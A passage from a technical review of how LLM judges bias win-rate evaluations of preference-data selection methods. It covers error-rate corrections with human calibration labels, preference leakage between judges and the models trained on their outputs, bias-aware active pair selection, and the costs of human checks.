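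Adjacent entries in this list are at least 5.8 points apart, which is more than BeeS's lead over the full set. GPT-4.1 recovered the full order in 86% of the 100 splits, but the splits share most of their data, so their results are closer to one finding than to 100 independent ones.

### Correcting the score with human labels

If the error rates are known, one can solve the equation for the true win rate:

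$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat q_1-(1-\hat q_0)}.$$

Lee and colleagues estimate $q_0$ and $q_1$ from a calibration sample, a set of comparisons that both people and the judge have labelled. For the first policy in the example, the estimates would be 0.65 and 0.80, and the formula gives $0.225/0.45=50\%$. For the second, it gives $0.33/0.60=55\%$, which puts the two policies back in the correct order.

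This works only if the formula uses separate error rates for each policy. With one shared pair of rates, it transforms every score in the same way and can't change their order. Researchers who suspect that the judge favours one selection strategy therefore need human labels on the answers of every policy they compare.

On the Arena data, Lee and colleagues used 10% of the comparisons for calibration and estimated the rates separately for each model. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. It did not always improve the ranking, as the share of splits with a fully correct order shows:

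| Judge | Share used for calibration | Raw verdicts | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

The correction helped the two judges that were consistently wrong, but with a small calibration sample it made GPT-4.1 worse. With a larger sample, the correction beat the raw verdicts on the remaining 60% of the data, but it still did worse than the raw verdicts on 90% of the data. For a judge that is already fairly good, noise in the estimated error rates can do more harm than the bias that the correction removes.

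The variance formula shows where this noise comes from. With $n$ judged prompts, and a calibration sample in which the policy won $m_1$ comparisons and lost $m_0$ according to people,

$$\mathrm{SE}^2\approx\frac{1}{(q_0+q_1-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{(1-\theta)^2q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\frac{\theta^2q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right].$$

If the judge is right 80% of the time, the denominator is 0.36 and the variance nearly triples. In the Arena test with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the 95% intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

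An alternative is the difference method, used in prediction-powered inference. It adds to the judge's average score the average amount by which human labels exceed the judge's verdicts in the calibration sample. Lee and colleagues reject it because it becomes biased if the share of true wins differs between the calibration sample and the test set. That is a real risk when researchers reuse old labels, but not when they draw the calibration prompts at random and have people judge the same policy's answers.

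The next table compares the options when the policy's true win rate is 55%, the judge evaluates 805 prompts, and 200 additional comparisons have human labels. Each cell gives the bias, then the standard error, in points.

| Method | Judge right 80% of the time | Judge right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −2.0 / 1.8 | −1.0 / 1.8 |
| Human labels only | 0 / 3.5 | 0 / 3.5 |
| Correction by error rates | 0 / 5.6 | 0 / 3.4 |
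| Difference method | 0 / 3.6 | 0 / 2.8 |

Researchers would do better to ignore the weaker judge's verdicts and average the 200 human labels. Lee and colleagues derive the general condition under which their own correction beats using the same human labels alone. If $q_0=q_1$, the judge must be right more than about 85% of the time, even with unlimited judged prompts. Just above that level, the correction helps only when the win rate is close to 50%.

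None of the seven judges tested met the condition on Arena comparisons between Alpaca-13B and other models, including Claude Opus 4.6. This means that none of them matched the voters more than 85% of the time both when Alpaca won and when it lost. On AlpacaEval, however, GPT-4.1-mini met the condition for estimating GPT-4's win rate. Some of the failures on Arena may be due to the voters. If a single vote reflects the majority's preference only 88% of the time, even a flawless judge would barely meet the condition.

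To get more out of a small human sample, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. This accepts some bias in return for less noise. In their summary, they report a mean squared error up to 9% lower than comparable methods, or up to 30% lower when they also group the examples by the judge's confidence. Reductions of that size would lower the typical error by about 5% and 16%. They estimate how often a model fails rather than how often it wins, but the same equations apply to a win rate without ties.

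### When the labeller and the judge are related

The judge's errors are most likely to favour a policy that has learned from the judge or from a similar model. Li and colleagues call this preference leakage. They distinguish three ways the model that produced the training data can be related to the judge. The two can be the same model, one can be trained from the other or on its output, or both can belong to one family, as two versions of GPT do.

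To measure the effect, they had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B and one of Qwen-2.5-14B on each set of answers. The three source models then judged the copies, or "students", against each other.

On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own Mistral student to Gemini's on 55.1% of prompts, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student on only 36.8%. The winning student therefore depended on which model was the judge.

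The paper's leakage score compares each judge's win rate for its own student with the average of the two judges. If the judges' win rates for one student average $w$ and differ by $d$, the score works out as

$$\frac{d}{4w(1-w)}.$$

Here $d$ is 18.3 points and $w$ is 46%, so the score is 18.4%. For win rates near 50%, the score is therefore almost the same as the number of points by which the two judges disagree. These are the scores in percent, first on Arena-Hard and then on AlpacaEval 2:

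| Student | GPT-4o and Gemini | GPT-4o and Llama | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.7 / 18.4 | −1.5 / 1.4 | 13.1 / 19.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 37.1 / 18.6 | 1.0 / 2.3 | 25.4 / 18.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but every large score involves Gemini. Either Gemini rates its own style unusually highly, or GPT-4o and Llama judge so similarly that comparing them can't reveal a bias. The human annotations suggest that Gemini favoured its own students the most, GPT-4o favoured its own less, and Llama the least.

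The effect depends on how close the relationship is. The following scores come from the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

| Relation of the data source to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, same prompts | 17.8 | 20.7 |
| Source trained on the judge's answers, new prompts | 18.3 | 26.3 |
| Same family and series | 10.1 | 7.6 |
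| Same family, older series | 3.3 | 2.2 |

Replacing GPT-4o with another recent GPT model therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Asking the judge whether it recognises its student isn't a useful check, because the judges' accuracy was close to chance.

### Does this carry over to selected preference pairs?

All the scores above come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the student copies text that the related model wrote. In preference data, the related model may only have marked one of two existing responses as better.

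Li and colleagues ran an experiment close to that case. They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had GPT-4o or Gemini mark the better of two responses to each prompt and trained with DPO on the labels. The leakage score was 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2, far below the 28.7% and 18.4% for fine-tuning. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a disagreement of 2.7 points between judges could easily be due to chance. The experiment also covers only one pair of students, so it supports the conclusion that leakage is weaker through labels than through fine-tuning, but it can't give a precise estimate of its size.

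In a comparison of selection strategies, all the policies usually learn from the same labeller, so much of the bias should affect them equally and cancel. The remaining bias comes from differences in how thoroughly each strategy's policy learns the labeller's preferences. These differences could still matter, since BeeS's leads over the full set are no larger than the leakage scores for DPO.

A selection strategy could increase leakage in two ways. It might keep the pairs on which the labeller's preference is clearest, including pairs where the preference is for a certain style. Or it might keep more pairs in which a relative of the judge wrote the chosen response, which would make training more like copying that model's text. Li and colleagues found that leakage in fine-tuning rose steadily with the share of data from the related model and had no safe threshold. Researchers could easily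 check the second possibility by counting which models wrote the chosen responses in each subset.

Leakage is also possible in the runs where Oh and colleagues used GPT-5 models as both labeller and judge. Random and active selection had the same labeller, so this doesn't obviously favour either. But the win rates show which strategy worked better for learning GPT-5's preferences, and people or an unrelated judge might see a different gap. Judging the saved answers with another developer's model, as Yao and colleagues did for DMAPO, would test this without new training.

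Prompting the judge to be fair does not remove its bias. Li and colleagues took human-labelled comparisons involving GPT-4 and models trained on its output. They measured the share of the favoured side's losses that the judge counted as wins, then subtracted the share of that side's wins that it counted as losses. The difference, $q_1-q_0$ in the error model, was 17.8 percentage points, which would raise a true win rate of 50% to about 59%.

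Warning the judge against self-preference left the difference at 18.3 points, and asking the judge to reason step by step reduced the difference to 15.6. Correcting the verdicts for a bias estimated on similar held-out comparisons reduced it to 7.3. The paper describes the comparisons in two ways, so the favoured answers may have been GPT-4's own rather than those of its student models.

### Selecting pairs with a biased labeller in mind

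Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, include the bias in the selection rule itself. Their language models act as labellers, and the aim is to learn what people prefer from many model labels and a few human ones. They represent a pair by the difference $X$ between its two responses' features, and assume that

$$P(\text{person prefers the first})=\sigma(X^\top\theta),\qquad P(\text{model prefers the first})=\sigma(X^\top\theta+W^\top a).$$

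In this model, $\theta$ describes human preferences, while $W$ and $a$ describe how the labelling model differs from them. A pair is useful only if it helps to separate $\theta$ from $W$ and $a$.

Suppose $\theta$ measures how much people value accuracy and $a$ measures the model's extra taste for length. If the more accurate response is also the longer one in every selected pair, the labels can't show which of the two the model was rewarding. If the accurate response is longer in half of the pairs and shorter in the other half, the two effects come apart. With $A$ for the information about $\theta$, $D$ for the information about $a$ and $C$ for their overlap, the useful information is

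$$A-CD^{-1}C^\top.$$

When there is one feature of each kind and each feature is 1 or −1, the first set of pairs has $A=C=D=1$ (up to a common factor), so no information remains. The second set has $C=0$, so all the information remains. The method, NAOD, picks the pairs that provide the most useful information, giving extra weight to errors in $\theta$ that would change a policy's behaviour.

Active selection can create a problem that a random sample doesn't have. A labelling model might favour long answers on some topics and short ones on others, so that its errors cancel over the whole pool. If a rule selected mostly from one kind of topic, the errors would no longer cancel.

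Du and colleagues tested NAOD on about 50,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 labelling models. They compared it with other rules, allowing each 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 model labels. The main measure was regret, the estimated loss from following the learned preferences instead of a reference fitted to separate human data. They also checked how often the learned preferences predicted held-out human choices.

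| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design, ignoring the bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

NAOD reduced regret by 29% compared with the same design without the bias adjustment, and by 59% compared with random selection. It predicted human choices 0.05 percentage points more accurately than random selection, or one extra correct prediction in 2,000. The entropy-based uncertainty rule did worse than random selection on both measures.

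The large gain in regret depends on a fitted reference, while the tiny gain in accuracy is measured directly against people's choices. NAOD also used 8,575 earlier comparisons, labelled by both people and models, to estimate how the models' labels differ from people's. The stated budgets don't count these comparisons. In a simulation, the adjusted design did worse than the simpler one when there was little earlier data. The experiments fit preference models but don't train a language model, so they don't show whether NAOD would improve a policy's answers. Testing on held-out human choices is still a useful precedent, because a rule can't score well on them merely by matching the labelling model's preferences.

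### Replacing the judge

A judge can also become unavailable, as AlpacaEval 2's standard judge reportedly did in March 2026. Li and colleagues had to switch from Gemini-1.5 to Gemini-2.0 during their study for the same reason.

Under the error model, scores from an old judge can't be compared directly with scores from a new one, even if the new judge is better. A policy with a true win rate of 20% would score 32% with a judge that is right 80% of the time, but 26% with one that is right 90% of the time. A researcher who compared a new policy's 26% from the new judge with an old baseline's 32% from the old judge would see a six-point loss, even though the two policies are equally good.

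A few policies scored by both judges are enough to convert the rest of one judge's scores to the other's if each judge's error rates are the same for all policies, because the two sets of scores are then related by a straight line. The disagreement between GPT-4o and Gemini over the same two students shows that this condition can't be relied on. The safe procedure is to save every policy's answers, including the baselines', and have the new judge score them all. At AlpacaEval's price of under $10 per policy, this costs far less than retraining.

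Length-controlled scores need an additional step when the judge changes, because the regression's difficulty values for the instructions come from GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts. Different instructions may be difficult for the reference model under another judge, so each judge should ideally have its own values. Estimating them by rejudging the answers of about 120 leaderboard models would cost up to $1,200 at the same price.

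### Checking a result with people

Correcting each policy's win rate separately is an inefficient way to use human labels when comparing two selection strategies. With the difference method and a judge that is right 80% of the time, the 200 labels per policy in the earlier example leave a standard error of 3.6 points on each score, so the gap between two independently corrected scores would have to exceed about 10 points to be distinguishable from noise. It is better to show people the two policies' answers side by side and ask which they prefer.

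BeeS's raw lead over the full set on UltraFeedback with the Base model implies that it should win about 57% of direct comparisons. Suppose most people prefer its answer on 57% of prompts, and each annotator matches the majority 88% of the time. BeeS would then get about 55% of the votes on average, and a study would need roughly 700 votes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 30 cents per comparison that AlpacaEval's developers reported, that would cost about $210.

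Those votes should come from 700 different prompts. Collecting three votes on each of 233 prompts makes each verdict more reliable, but the loss of prompts outweighs that gain and reduces the signal-to-noise ratio by about 30%. The prompts also have to be a random sample. Collecting votes only on prompts where two judges disagree would help to decide which judge is better on those prompts, but it wouldn't give a win rate for the whole benchmark.
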